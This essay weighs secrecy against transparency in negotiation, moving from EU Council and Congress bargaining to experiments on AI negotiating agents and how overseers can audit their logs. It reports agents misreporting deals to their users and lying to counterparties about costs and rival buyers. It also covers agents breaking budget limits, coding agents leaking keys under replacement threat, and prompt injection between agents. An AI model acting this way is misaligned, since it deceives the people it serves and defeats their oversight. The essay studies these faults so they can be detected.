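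Ministers were debating over lunch before most of the reforms, and in 1997 energy ministers spent a whole afternoon doing so. Some private meals also have purposes other than avoiding an audience. The Irish Times' *Barry's tea, brack and quiet deals* (2025) describes breakfasts held before EU summits by national leaders who want tougher migration policies, a group that has grown to 14 of the 27. Summits are already closed to the public, so these leaders must have some other reason to meet early, such as agreeing on a common line before they face the rest. The growth in lunches could partly reflect the same need, since conversation is harder in an enlarged Council. Kleine and Huntington's correlations can't fully separate that need from the wish to avoid being seen.

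Their results are compatible with Hagemann and Franchino's. One reason published records caused no gridlock may be that ministers could still settle difficult points over lunch. Kleine and Huntington (2024) write in *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement*, a summary of their research, that lunch conversations do make agreement easier. Nobody has observed how the Council would perform if it published its records and had no private rooms.

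The lunches came closest to disappearing during the Covid pandemic, when ministers met by video. According to Kleine, negotiations risked becoming harder. Ministers left more of the work to their ambassadors in Brussels, who still met in person. The pandemic also disrupted much else, so this is only a hint, but the bargaining again moved to whatever private setting remained.

### What the Council means by efficiency

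Novak and Hillebrandt (2019) point out in *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* that people who defend secrecy as "efficient" may mean several things. They may mean that talks go faster, that negotiators stay free to change position, that governments can still carry out a law they opposed, or that negotiators keep putting their positions in writing.

The two researchers read the Council's replies to citizens who appealed when it refused them a document. The Council's most common reason for refusing was that publication would stop representatives from changing position and so prevent a compromise. It also frequently argued that negotiators who feared publicity would talk instead of writing things down. It did not argue that publication would slow decisions, possibly because it doubted this would count as a legitimate reason. The shorter negotiations in Hagemann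 and Franchino's data are therefore evidence against an objection the Council hardly makes. They don't show whether ministers found it harder to change their minds in public.

Novak and Hillebrandt doubt several parts of the case for secrecy. Negotiators also bluff and strike side deals in private, so secrecy doesn't guarantee frankness. A government that votes against a law in public can tell its citizens that it fought and lost, which may make the law easier to carry out. Publicity can also speed up talks by embarrassing governments that stall over definitions. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this kind of pressure the "civilising force of hypocrisy". People who must justify themselves in public drop their most selfish arguments, even if their motives stay the same.

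But they find two of the Council's worries more convincing. People do seem less willing to back down from a position they have taken in public, and James Madison thought publicity would have prevented the delegates at Philadelphia from agreeing on the American Constitution. The other worry is that negotiators will stop writing things down, leaving outsiders with less information than before the reform.

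### Private messages in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can change who sees the messages while keeping the rest of the negotiation the same. Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman had groups of five students divide 250 tokens, worth $5 in total. The computer picked one member at random to propose a division, and all five voted on it. If the proposal failed, the pot shrank by a fifth and the group tried again. In some sessions, members could first send messages to the whole group or privately to any member.

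In *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014), 235 students played bargaining games in which a proposal needed three of five votes to pass. In theory, the proposer should offer two members 40 tokens each, keep 170 and give the other two nothing. Proposers in earlier experiments had taken far less. Once members could send messages, proposers took significantly more, close to the prediction. Members privately told the proposer how little they would accept and undercut one another to be included in the deal.

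The effect reversed when all five members had to agree. *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) reports an experiment with 155 students under this rule. Without messages, the proposer took the largest share in more than 85% of the agreed divisions. Delays occurred in 44% of cases, and groups lost about 15% of the money. With messages, more than 90% of the agreed divisions were exactly equal, delays fell below 7%, and groups kept 99% of the money. Most messages went to the whole group and appealed to fairness, while members who wrote privately lobbied for themselves.

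That experiment allowed both kinds of message, so it can't show what publicity alone does. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman (2016) required every message in the competitive setting to be public. Members then competed less, and the outcomes were more equal.

A manufacturer that plays five suppliers against one another is in much the same position as the proposer under majority voting. If its agent had to conduct every negotiation in front of all five, the suppliers might stop undercutting each other, and the manufacturer would lose money. A manufacturer with only one possible supplier has no such advantage to lose. The experiments involved no voters or managers, so they are evidence about opening messages to the other bargainers, not to an outside audience. The researchers' software also recorded the private messages, so a full log of the auction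 existed even though rivals couldn't read each other's bids.

### Negotiators who answer to somebody else

Experiments on negotiators who must answer to constituents go back at least to one by Klimoski and Ash in 1974. In 1994, Daniel Druckman reviewed research on compromise in negotiations. In *Closed-Door Compromise*, an article for the Social Science Research Council, the political scientists Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong cite his review for the claim that privacy makes negotiators more flexible because it shields them from constituents and reduces the pressure to save face.

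The effect of accountability seems to depend on whether negotiators expect to work together again. In a 1984 experiment, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found that accountability to constituents made bargaining more contentious and joint results worse when negotiators expected no further cooperation. When they did expect it, accountability improved joint results. This would help explain why the Council, whose ministers meet repeatedly, coped with published records. A firm that uses an AI agent for a one-off purchase has less reason to expect to cope as well.

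Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong also ran an experiment with 208 legislators and 141 staff members at a 2017 conference of American state legislatures. Participants read about a spending dispute in an area they cared about, in which legislators from the opposing party invited a legislator to discuss a compromise. In half of the versions, a local reporter would be in the room to cover the proposals and counterproposals. In the other half, the meeting was closed to the press, but the newspaper still planned to report the outcome. The experiment therefore compared open-door with closed-door bargaining, since the public would learn the result either way.

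Legislators thought a compromise was less likely in the public meeting, but that politicians would be more willing to attend it, perhaps because voters distrust secret meetings. These are predictions about an imaginary meeting, and the legislators may have been repeating a common belief about politics. Still, they know their own voters. In other work, the same researchers found that nearly a quarter of state legislators vote against compromises that would move policy toward what they want, and that those who feared punishment from voters, especially in primary elections, were more likely to do so.

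### The quarrel over Congress

Both camps in American politics often cite the 2011 budget talks between President Obama and House Speaker John Boehner. The two men tried to negotiate in private over taxes and the cost of social programs. Oldham writes in *Is Too Much Transparency Crippling Congressional Deal-Making?* that both sides gave press conferences and leaked details to damage each other. Conservative Republicans were furious that Boehner was considering tax increases, and the deal collapsed.

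Sarah Binder and Frances Lee argue that privacy is particularly useful for deals that combine several issues. Each party gives way on something it cares less about in return for something it cares about more. The concessions make sense only as a package, so leaking one of them on its own can wreck the deal. For example, a manufacturer might accept slower delivery in exchange for a lower price. If its factory managers hear only about the slower delivery, they may start fighting the contract before they learn about the price.

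In *The Limits of Legislative Transparency*, Binder gives the example of the Senate's 2013 immigration bill, which four Democrats and four Republicans drafted in private. If the Democrats had leaked the Republicans' agreement to a path to citizenship before linking it to border security, Republican voters would have pressed their senators to abandon the talks. The group kept quiet, and a large bipartisan majority of the Senate passed the bill after public committee hearings and debate.

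Gary Bass, Danielle Brian and Norman Eisen reply that there is little evidence that more secrecy would produce more deals. As Oldham recounts, they point to the Super Committee, which Congress set up in 2011 to agree on ways to reduce the deficit. It met in secret and still failed, because the parties disagreed about policy. They warn that secrecy gives special interests more influence, and that a bipartisan deal isn't necessarily a good one. They also note that approval of Congress rose for ten years after cameras arrived in the House in 1979, but this is weak evidence that openness builds trust, because many other things could have caused the rise.

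The Super Committee's failure shows that secrecy isn't enough to produce a deal, but that is consistent with Binder's claim that privacy can sometimes be necessary. She herself cites a bipartisan House group that also worked on immigration and broke up before making progress. She attributes Congress's productivity in 2009–10 and its deadlock in 2011–12 mainly to which party controlled each chamber and the White House. Her claim about privacy is harder to test than the idea that secrecy is enough, because nobody can repeat the Senate talks with a leak to see whether the outcome changes. Both camps also chose examples to support their arguments, so a few famous negotiations can't show how often secrecy helps.

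A private negotiation can succeed partly because the people who would have objected learn about it too late. Oldham cites James Curry's research on the House of Representatives, which found that party leaders already draft bills in secret and change them shortly before members consider them. Ordinary members rarely understand everything they are voting on and rely on their leaders to explain it.

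### From one room to another

Publishing a negotiator's position is different from broadcasting the conversation that produced it. The Council's voting records and formal statements show where governments ended up, but not each offer a minister considered and dropped. In the Senate's immigration talks, too, the public could examine the finished bill before the vote without having heard the bargaining. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose view Oldham also describes, would give the public the reasons for a decision but not necessarily access to the process.

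The evidence fits that distinction fairly well. The clearest signs of harm come from exposing tentative concessions during the talks, as in Obama and Boehner's negotiations. The Council seems to have kept working after it began publishing positions. But no study has compared the two kinds of opening directly, and the Council introduced both within about a decade. It is therefore hard to say how much harm live debates would do in an institution without lunches where members could negotiate privately.

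Negotiators can also keep meeting officially but put less in the record. In December 2024 the European Commission decided to publish minutes of its officials' meetings with lobbyists. *Meeting minutes charade* (2025), an article by The Good Lobby, a group that campaigns for more openness, criticizes the published minutes for often containing almost no information. These are lobbying meetings rather than negotiations, but negotiators who must publish minutes could also write uninformative ones. According to JCMS's *The Council 'repairs' EU transparency rules informally*, environment ministers rely on unwritten norms where they find the formal transparency rules too restrictive or too lenient.

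Even when AI agents negotiate on a logged platform, the people behind them can still settle terms privately. The manufacturer's manager and the supplier's could agree on $80 by phone, then have their agents exchange a few offers on the platform until they reach that price. The log would contain every message the agents sent, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about how the two firms had arrived at the price.

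## How AI agents bargain when more is disclosed or someone is watching

Researchers can run experiments more easily on AI agents than on ministers. They can repeat the same negotiation many times, change only what the agents know or who takes part, and compare the results. They can also test separately the effects of the counterparty learning more and of the principal being present, which the evidence on human negotiators mostly mixes together.

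### Finding better trades and claiming more of the gains

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three kinds of market. In the main tests, copies of one model played every role, and their instructions told them to gain as much as possible for themselves. The researchers varied how much each agent learned about the others at the start:

- With the *least* information, an agent knew its own values but nothing specific about the other side's.
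- With *coarse* information, it also received a hint, such as which goods the other side preferred or whether any price would suit both.
- With *full* information, it saw the other side's exact values.

In the $60/$100 negotiation, the coarse hint would be that a deal is possible. Full information would show both limits to both agents.

Exact values can help agents find a trade that creates more surplus, which the researchers call *value discovery*. They can also help an agent take a larger share of the surplus (*value capture*), which can shrink the total. Suppose one firm has two tons of steel to spare and another has two tons of copper. The steel owner values steel at $30 a ton and copper at $70. The copper owner values copper at $20 and steel at $80.

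| Swap | Steel owner's gain | Copper owner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tons of steel for two of copper | $80 | $120 | $200 |
| One ton of steel for two of copper | $110 | $40 | $150 |

The second swap wastes $50 of surplus, but the steel owner prefers it. An agent that knew only that the copper owner wanted steel would have to guess whether they would refuse such a demand, while one with the exact figures could see that they would still gain $40 and might well accept.

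Several strong models seem to have used the figures in this way. In markets with two goods, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gains with coarse information and 90.8% with full information. The harm was clearest in markets where the agent that moved second had more room to exploit the other. There, the number of counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but shrank the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second mover gained 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first mover lost 22.5.

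By contrast, full information raised the total for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6% of the possible gains, and both sides benefited. GPT-6 Luna also improved, from 68.9% to 79.0%. With only a hint, both models had missed more than a quarter of the possible gains, so exact values probably gave them more useful information than they gave Sol.

Exact values also became more useful as trades grew more complicated. With ten goods to trade, full information led all ten models to propose better trades, and nine of them achieved higher gains. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. A supply contract that covers price, volume, delivery and warranty is more like these markets than a swap of two goods, so a firm may miss some gains by hiding all its priorities.

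It needn't reveal them all at the start, though. When Erdogan and colleagues let agents exchange twelve messages instead of two, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points if the agents had begun with the least information, but by only 2.8 if they had begun with full information. The agents could apparently learn much of the undisclosed information by asking for it. Each agent must then decide what to reveal in its answers, which is an advantage only if its judgment is good.

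### When there is only a price to divide

In the single-price games, the researchers used a score named after the mathematician John Nash to measure whether the agents agreed and how evenly they split the surplus. The score is 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)², where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets the whole surplus or the talks fail.

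With *v* at $100 and *c* at $60, a price of $80 scores 4 × 20 × 20 / 40² = 1, and a price of $95 scores 4 × 5 × 35 / 40², or about 0.44. A price of $65 scores the same as $95, because the score does not depend on which side did better.

Full information often made agreement more likely but the split less even. When the agents could exchange four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but lowered the average score of its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24. In the running example, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a price of $72 or $88, and 0.24 to about $62.50 or $97.50.

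The split depended heavily on who could make the last offer. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or refuse it. As the seller under full information, GPT-5.1 took 97.3% of the surplus when it moved first and 0.4% when it moved second. The manufacturer would pay almost $99 in the first case and just over $60 in the second. Longer talks gave the weaker side a chance to make a counteroffer. For Claude Opus 5.5, the average score of agreements under full information rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

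In six-message negotiations, full information improved the overall score for seven of the ten models. The worst exception was xAI's Grok 4.7, whose overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 even though it reached agreement every time. Its sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second.

A leak usually exposes only one side's limit, and Erdogan and colleagues tested this case. When the seller opened a two-message negotiation, sellers of all ten models gained more if they alone knew both limits than if both sides had only the coarse hint. When the buyer opened, sellers of nine models gained nothing from knowing both limits, because a seller that can only accept or refuse has little use for the buyer's ceiling. So if the manufacturer's $100 leaks, the damage may depend on whether the supplier's agent can still name a price. This result is less bleak than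 Liu's, in which a counterparty scripted to exploit the limit took everything.

The effect of full information also depended on the size of the surplus. In tests that paired different models, full information helped all six pairings when the surplus was $15 or less. Without it, the agents may fail to agree on a price within such a narrow range. When the surplus was above $35, as it is in the running example, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 13.3 to 28.4 percentage points lower with full information.

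### Auctions in which agents priced themselves out

Disclosure did the most damage in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final, sealed price. The highest bid was matched with the lowest asking price, the next highest bid with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. With coarse information, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. With full information, they also knew the actual values and costs.

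Full information cut the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 from 94.6% of the possible total to 64.1%, and those of Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse, although Claude Sonnet 5 fell by less than two percentage points. The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but trades failed because sellers asked for prices further above their costs and, for every model but one, buyers bid further below their values.

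Suppose the manufacturer's agent knows that the supplier would accept $60, and the supplier's agent knows that the manufacturer would pay $100. A bid of $65 and an asking price of $95 both look reasonable, but together they produce no sale. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, trades fail because neither side knows the other's value. In these auctions both sides have that information, but they have no way to coordinate on one of the many acceptable prices. This would also explain why the losses were greatest where the gap between value and cost was widest. Agents that can exchange several offers may be able to correct the mismatch, so the result is mainly a concern for sealed bids in a single round.

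### Giving the values to a mediator

Full information worked much better when it was given to an agent that wasn't bargaining for itself. In a further test of four models, Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a mediator and told it to maximize the two sides' total gains. It proposed a trade, which each side could privately accept or reject. When the mediator had exact values, it came close to the maximum total gains. Agents that negotiated directly in the same 30 markets did better with coarse information than with full information.

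The mediator did worse than direct negotiation when it had little information, because it couldn't learn more through conversation. It also differed from the bargaining agents in its aim and rules, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of moving the information. The researchers supplied the true values, which real principals would have a reason to misstate, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies.

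The same caution applies to all the experiments, because every figure an agent received was true, while a real agent would have to decide whether to believe a stranger's stated costs. The bargaining results also come from only 15 pairs of values and costs. But the models differed too much to support a general rule that disclosure helps or hurts AI agents, so a firm that changes its model may need to reconsider what it reveals.

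### Supply contracts when only the buyer knows the demand

Liang and Xu studied the more common situation in which one side knows something the other doesn't. The buyer knew how strong demand for its product was but the seller did not, and the two negotiated a quantity and a payment. Their agents nearly always reached agreement, and they captured 95.4% of the maximum surplus if delay didn't reduce it. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers who calculate perfectly and learn from each offer. In a version where each round of delay greatly reduced the surplus, the extra rounds used up between 21% and 34% of the maximum.

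Liang and Xu treat that cost as a stress test. Software can finish three rounds in seconds, so few firms would lose anything like a quarter of the surplus. The slower models did better. The most capable took 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% efficiency, while the least capable took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%. The seller never learned the buyer's demand in these negotiations, so the results don't show how much disclosure would have reduced the delay.

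The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable group never did. Extra information may prevent some of these errors. In the single-price games, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making deal in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information, in 5 of 90 with coarse information and in none with full information. In 11 of those 13 cases, its written reasoning included a recommendation to refuse. A simple program that compares the price with the agent's limit would catch such errors without showing anything to the counterparty.

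A finding by Liang and Xu supports more selective disclosure. Both agents' instructions stated how patient each side was, meaning how little it lost by waiting. These announced figures explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. A principal can write any level of patience into its agent's instructions, however much it would really lose by waiting. Like Schelling's buyer whose directors have fixed its maximum price, a manufacturer might gain by showing the supplier a chosen part of its mandate. The agents in the experiment took the announced patience as fact, but a real supplier would want some proof.

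### When the principal takes part

The agents discussed so far all worked from written instructions, with no principal present. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models to find out what a principal's presence changes. In one game, which closely resembles the running example, a seller makes a widget for 40 units of a fictional currency and a buyer values it at 90.

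In half the settings, one side had a user, played by another language model. The user gave the agent opening instructions, answered its questions in a private channel and had to approve the final deal. The other side's agent worked alone. In the main experiment the user saw its own conversation with the agent but not the messages between the two agents.

Adding a user to a side raised its payout by 13.7% on average. The increase was 35.8% in the widget sale and close to zero in two games where players divide several kinds of goods and can gain by trading what they value less. In Erdogan and colleagues' terms, the user seems to have helped more with capture than with discovery.

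Compared with agents without a user, agents with one opened with more aggressive offers in some games, conceded in smaller steps in most, and made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. They also described a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.4% of negotiations instead of 2.9%. One user called its goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable.

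This resembles the posturing in Fingleton and Raith's model, and human negotiators have also bargained more contentiously when they answered to constituents. But an agent in that model takes a hard line because its principal will see the offers, and these users couldn't see them. Pan and colleagues added a passive user, who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", to separate the effect of a user's presence from that of its advice. They also tried a user who gave real advice at the start and was passive afterwards.

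| User's role | Change in payout | Misconduct toward the user | Misconduct toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | (baseline) | Not possible | 2.6% of runs |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Advice at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

A passive user, who said nothing useful, did not raise payouts, so the higher payouts with an active user must come from what the user says. But misconduct toward the counterparty did rise with a passive user, from 2.6% to 3.7% of runs, which is a little over a third of the increase with an active user. The researchers don't know why. Negotiations with a user last longer, which leaves more room for error, but length accounts for only about a third of the gap in misconduct between agents with an active user and agents with none.

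### What the agents did wrong

"Misconduct" covers some fairly innocent mistakes. Most misconduct toward the counterparty consisted of inaccurate statements about the talks, such as an agent claiming that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the real increase was $200. Agents also invented deadlines and rival buyers, or promised things that weren't open to negotiation. None of this improved their payouts, so it looks more like unreliability than cunning.

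Agents mainly misbehaved toward users by misreporting to them, in about 13% of runs. The total rate of misbehavior toward users, 14.3%, isn't an increase in the ordinary sense, since an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. The average also depends heavily on one older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which misbehaved toward its user in half of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%, and the average for the seven models other than Haiku is about 9%. A language model did the labeling, and Pan and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with a researcher's labels on 20 negotiations.

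In one example of misreporting, the counterparty offered a user two hats, but the agent told the user that the offer also included a ball. The user agreed. When the software then displayed the true terms for approval, the agent blamed the system for the difference, and the user refused the deal.

In the other example, a user told their agent to offer $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side wouldn't move. The agent accepted $43 immediately, then told the user that the other side had held firm. The user approved. The terms shown to the user were accurate this time, and the user could have learned that the agent's account was false only by reading the messages between the agents.

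Many of the misreports apparently came at the approval stage. When Pan and colleagues removed the user's final approval in a further test with four of the models, misconduct toward users fell from 13.4% to 4.3% of runs. Firms often require approval to keep control over large purchases, but their managers may be deciding from a summary that the agent got wrong. This is a reason to have the software show the exact terms alongside the summary.

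### Users who could read the messages

The main experiment tested the principal's involvement, not the effect of leaving a record. Pan and colleagues came closer to testing that effect in another variant with the same four models, in which the user could read everything the agents said to each other. Misconduct did not fall. Misconduct toward users occurred in 13.9% of runs, compared with 13.4% when they couldn't read the messages, and misconduct toward counterparties occurred in 7.6%, compared with 5.5%. The difference for counterparties is only just larger than chance would readily produce.

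The researchers don't mention telling the agents that the user could read the exchange, and an agent can't respond to an observer it doesn't know about, so the variant doesn't show that transparency has no effect on AI agents. It does suggest that access alone isn't enough, since the simulated users could check their agents' reports and the misreports continued. A busy manager with the same access might do no better.

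The experiment also didn't vary logging. Whether or not an agent had a user, the standard instructions said that its private reasoning was "logged for research" and that the other participants would never see it, so any effect of this wording would be present on both sides of the comparison. Neither Erdogan and colleagues nor Liang and Xu compared logged with unlogged negotiations. None of the three studies compared agents told that an auditor would read the record, agents told that the public would, and agents told nothing about a reader.

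Researchers could easily run such a test by repeating the widget sale, adding one sentence about the future reader to some agents' instructions, and measuring offers, breakdowns and false statements. Until someone reports a result, claims that logging will make AI agents more honest, or make them posture, rest on analogy with people and on the observation that even a passive user changes what agents do. The analogy is weaker for a record that someone may open months later than for a user who answers during the talks.

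### Whether agents can keep a secret

A principal can choose what the counterparty learns only if its agent can keep a secret, but agents sometimes protect a limit in ways that serve the principal badly. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 received an offer of $25. It calculated in its private reasoning that accepting would bring a profit of $2.60, but told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. The buyer, GPT-5.1, believed this and raised its offer to $26, close to its own limit of $26.60. The seller refused again, and both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that one such case doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

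*Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a study by the software company AE Studio in which cheap AI coding agents handed over secret keys, the credentials that let software into protected systems, after other agents offered to help with their stalled tasks. The agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when they were told that failure would mean replacement.

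An agent in a stalled negotiation faces temptations similar to a coding agent's, though negotiating is a different task and a more expensive model may be more careful. A supplier's agent could offer to look for a better price if it is told the budget, the figure the manufacturer most wants to hide. A purchasing manager who threatens to switch vendors unless the agent closes more deals may add to the pressure.

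Repeated contact may make leaks more likely. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated thousands of agents in many communities over a month on a social platform modeled on Moltbook, a network for AI agents. The agents violated privacy more in extended exchanges than in tests with a single question. A firm that tests its purchasing agent by asking it once for the $100 limit could therefore miss a leak that happens by the tenth message or at next year's renewal.

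The safest way to keep a figure secret is not to give it to the agent. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents with a user normally didn't receive the user's private figures and had to ask for guidance. In the test with four models, their payouts were 24.0% higher than without a user. Giving the agents the figures as well raised the gain only to 24.2%. So a manufacturer with someone available to answer questions could apparently withhold the $100 figure from its agent without lowering its payout much.

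But such an agent keeps returning to its principal with reports and requests for approval, and agents misreported most in those exchanges. A firm running 2,000 negotiations at once also has nobody to answer all the questions. It could instead give each agent only the $85 limit that it can accept without approval, and have separate software pass anything higher to a person. The supplier could then extract $85 from a careless agent, but not $100.

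## What a negotiation record lets an overseer find

An agent that knows only its $85 limit can still serve the manufacturer badly. It might pay $84 when the supplier would have taken $70, or get a fair price and then give its manager a false account of the talks. An overseer (anyone who checks the agent's conduct afterwards) can look for five main faults. The overseer can rarely detect any of them from the signed contract, and needs a different part of the record for each.

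| Fault | Where the evidence lies | Would the final deal alone show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the mandate | The mandate and approvals, set against the price and messages | Only a broken price limit, and only to a reader who knows the limit |
| Misreporting to the principal | The agent's report, set against the messages between the agents | No |
| Deceiving the counterparty | The messages, set against what the sending agent knew | No |
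| Losing regularly to stronger agents | Offers and prices from many negotiations | No, because one poor price may be bad luck |
| Rival firms' agents keeping prices high | Prices and costs across the market, and any messages between the rivals | No, because each price can look reasonable |

### Breaking the mandate

An overseer who has the agent's instructions can check whether it kept to its price limit by comparing the limit with the agreed price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, nine language models negotiated over 50 products, with budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. The worst buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%, while the other seven stayed below 5%. Agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. Some of these budgets were too low for any sensible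 deal, and the agent should have walked away.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in stronger models. Five models bought from and sold to one another and copies of themselves across 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In a third of the listings, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any sale broke at least one agent's limit. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. With each of the other buyers, sellers did so at most 0.4% of the time on average.

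An agent can therefore pass its owner's tests and still break its limit when it meets a more forceful counterparty. The owner's log will show the breach but may not record which model was on the other side, so the owner may struggle to tell why a reliable agent failed.

Bergemann and colleagues could count breaches automatically because their agents used separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. In ordinary chat, "$90" may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. *The Automated but Risky Game* used free conversation, so it needed another language model to identify the current offer in each exchange and whether the buyer had accepted it.

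A numerical check misses breaches that leave the price within the limit. The buyers in that experiment had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked early on. Sellers then quoted prices close to that budget, sometimes above the retail price, and buyers accepted. Suppose a product retails at $1,000 and the buyer's budget is $1,200. A price of $1,100 passes the budget check. Comparing it with the retail price shows that something went wrong, but only the messages show that the buyer revealed its budget.

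A disappointing result may also come from a poor mandate. In Project Swap, the book exchange, each agent learned its person's tastes in a five-minute chat. Anthropic then compared the agent's ranking of ten books with the person's own. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about people. An overseer who couldn't see the opening chat could easily blame the negotiator for a misunderstanding that began before the negotiation.

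According to Ifeng's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), some agents in the exchange also deliberately took books their users had ranked lower so that every participant would go home with one. A colleague might approve, but a purchasing manager probably wouldn't. The trade looks the same whether the agent was generous or bargained badly, so the overseer would have to look for the difference in the messages or the written reasoning.

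### Comparing two conversations

Misreporting is harder to find because it involves two conversations. Suppose the supplier's agent opens at $92, and the manufacturer's agent needs approval for anything above $85. In its fifth message, the supplier's agent says it could accept $84 for a two-year contract. The manufacturer's agent then tells its manager that the supplier has refused to move from $92 and recommends accepting. The manager approves, and the two firms sign at $92.

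An overseer can find the fault only by comparing the report with the fifth message. Someone who read only the messages would see an offer that the buyer didn't take up, which might be reasonable, since the manufacturer may not want a two-year contract. The report on its own describes a stubborn supplier and makes a recommendation that seems sensible. Checking the mandate wouldn't reveal the fault either, because the manager did approve the price.

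Publishing the negotiation transcript would therefore not expose the agent, because the public wouldn't know what the agent had told its manager. The supplier wouldn't know either, although it took part in every exchange. Only the manufacturer has both the transcript and the agent's report, and only if its system kept the report exactly as delivered. An outside examiner would also need both.

This fault is common enough to be worth looking for. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents misreported to their users in about 13% of runs. It also occurs outside bargaining. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had their own email accounts, files and memory. Several times, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

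Software can do part of the comparison by listing every logged offer and flagging any report that gives a different figure. This would catch an agent that reported an $84 offer as $92. Checking claims such as "they held firm" requires judgment, and omissions are even harder to catch. An agent that never mentions the two-year offer has written nothing false for a program to flag, so the reader has to go through the messages and check what the report left out.

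### What the agent told the other side

To find out whether an agent deceived the counterparty, an overseer has to compare the agent's messages with what it knew, and the counterparty usually has only the messages. If the supplier's agent writes that another buyer has offered $90, the manufacturer can't tell whether that buyer exists. The supplier's log of its other negotiations would show whether it does, but the manufacturer has no right to see that log.

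An agent in Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, made up a harmless excuse while arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. It said that it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online and had lost track of being an AI agent. An overseer could tell from the record that the statement had no basis, but Anthropic's explanation for it is still a guess.

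The same uncertainty arises when money is at stake. The Claude Sonnet 5 seller that refused a profitable offer by saying it was below cost plainly contradicted its own reasoning, but it could have been bluffing or mistaken. Human negotiators also say "I can't go above $70" when they can, and few people would call that fraud. An overseer needs a rule about which false statements count as deception before searching the messages for it.

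Some attacks on the counterparty are visible in the messages themselves. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. Ifeng reports that one agent tried to make another reveal private information through *prompt injection*, which means putting commands in a message in the hope that the receiving model will obey them as if they came from its principal. The target's owner has these messages in its own log and can search them for such commands without the other side's help.

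### Losing a little on every deal

Project Deal gives the clearest evidence that people may not notice when a better agent beats theirs. Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100 and had Claude ask them what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Three more markets ran at the same time with the same people and goods. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The participants didn't know about this difference.

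Comparing the same items across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences when the median price is $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

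The participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

These people saw their complete results and still missed the pattern. Anthropic could see it only because it had sold the same goods several times with different agents. A real owner sells the bicycle once and has no other sale to compare it with, so $38 for a broken bicycle looks fine.

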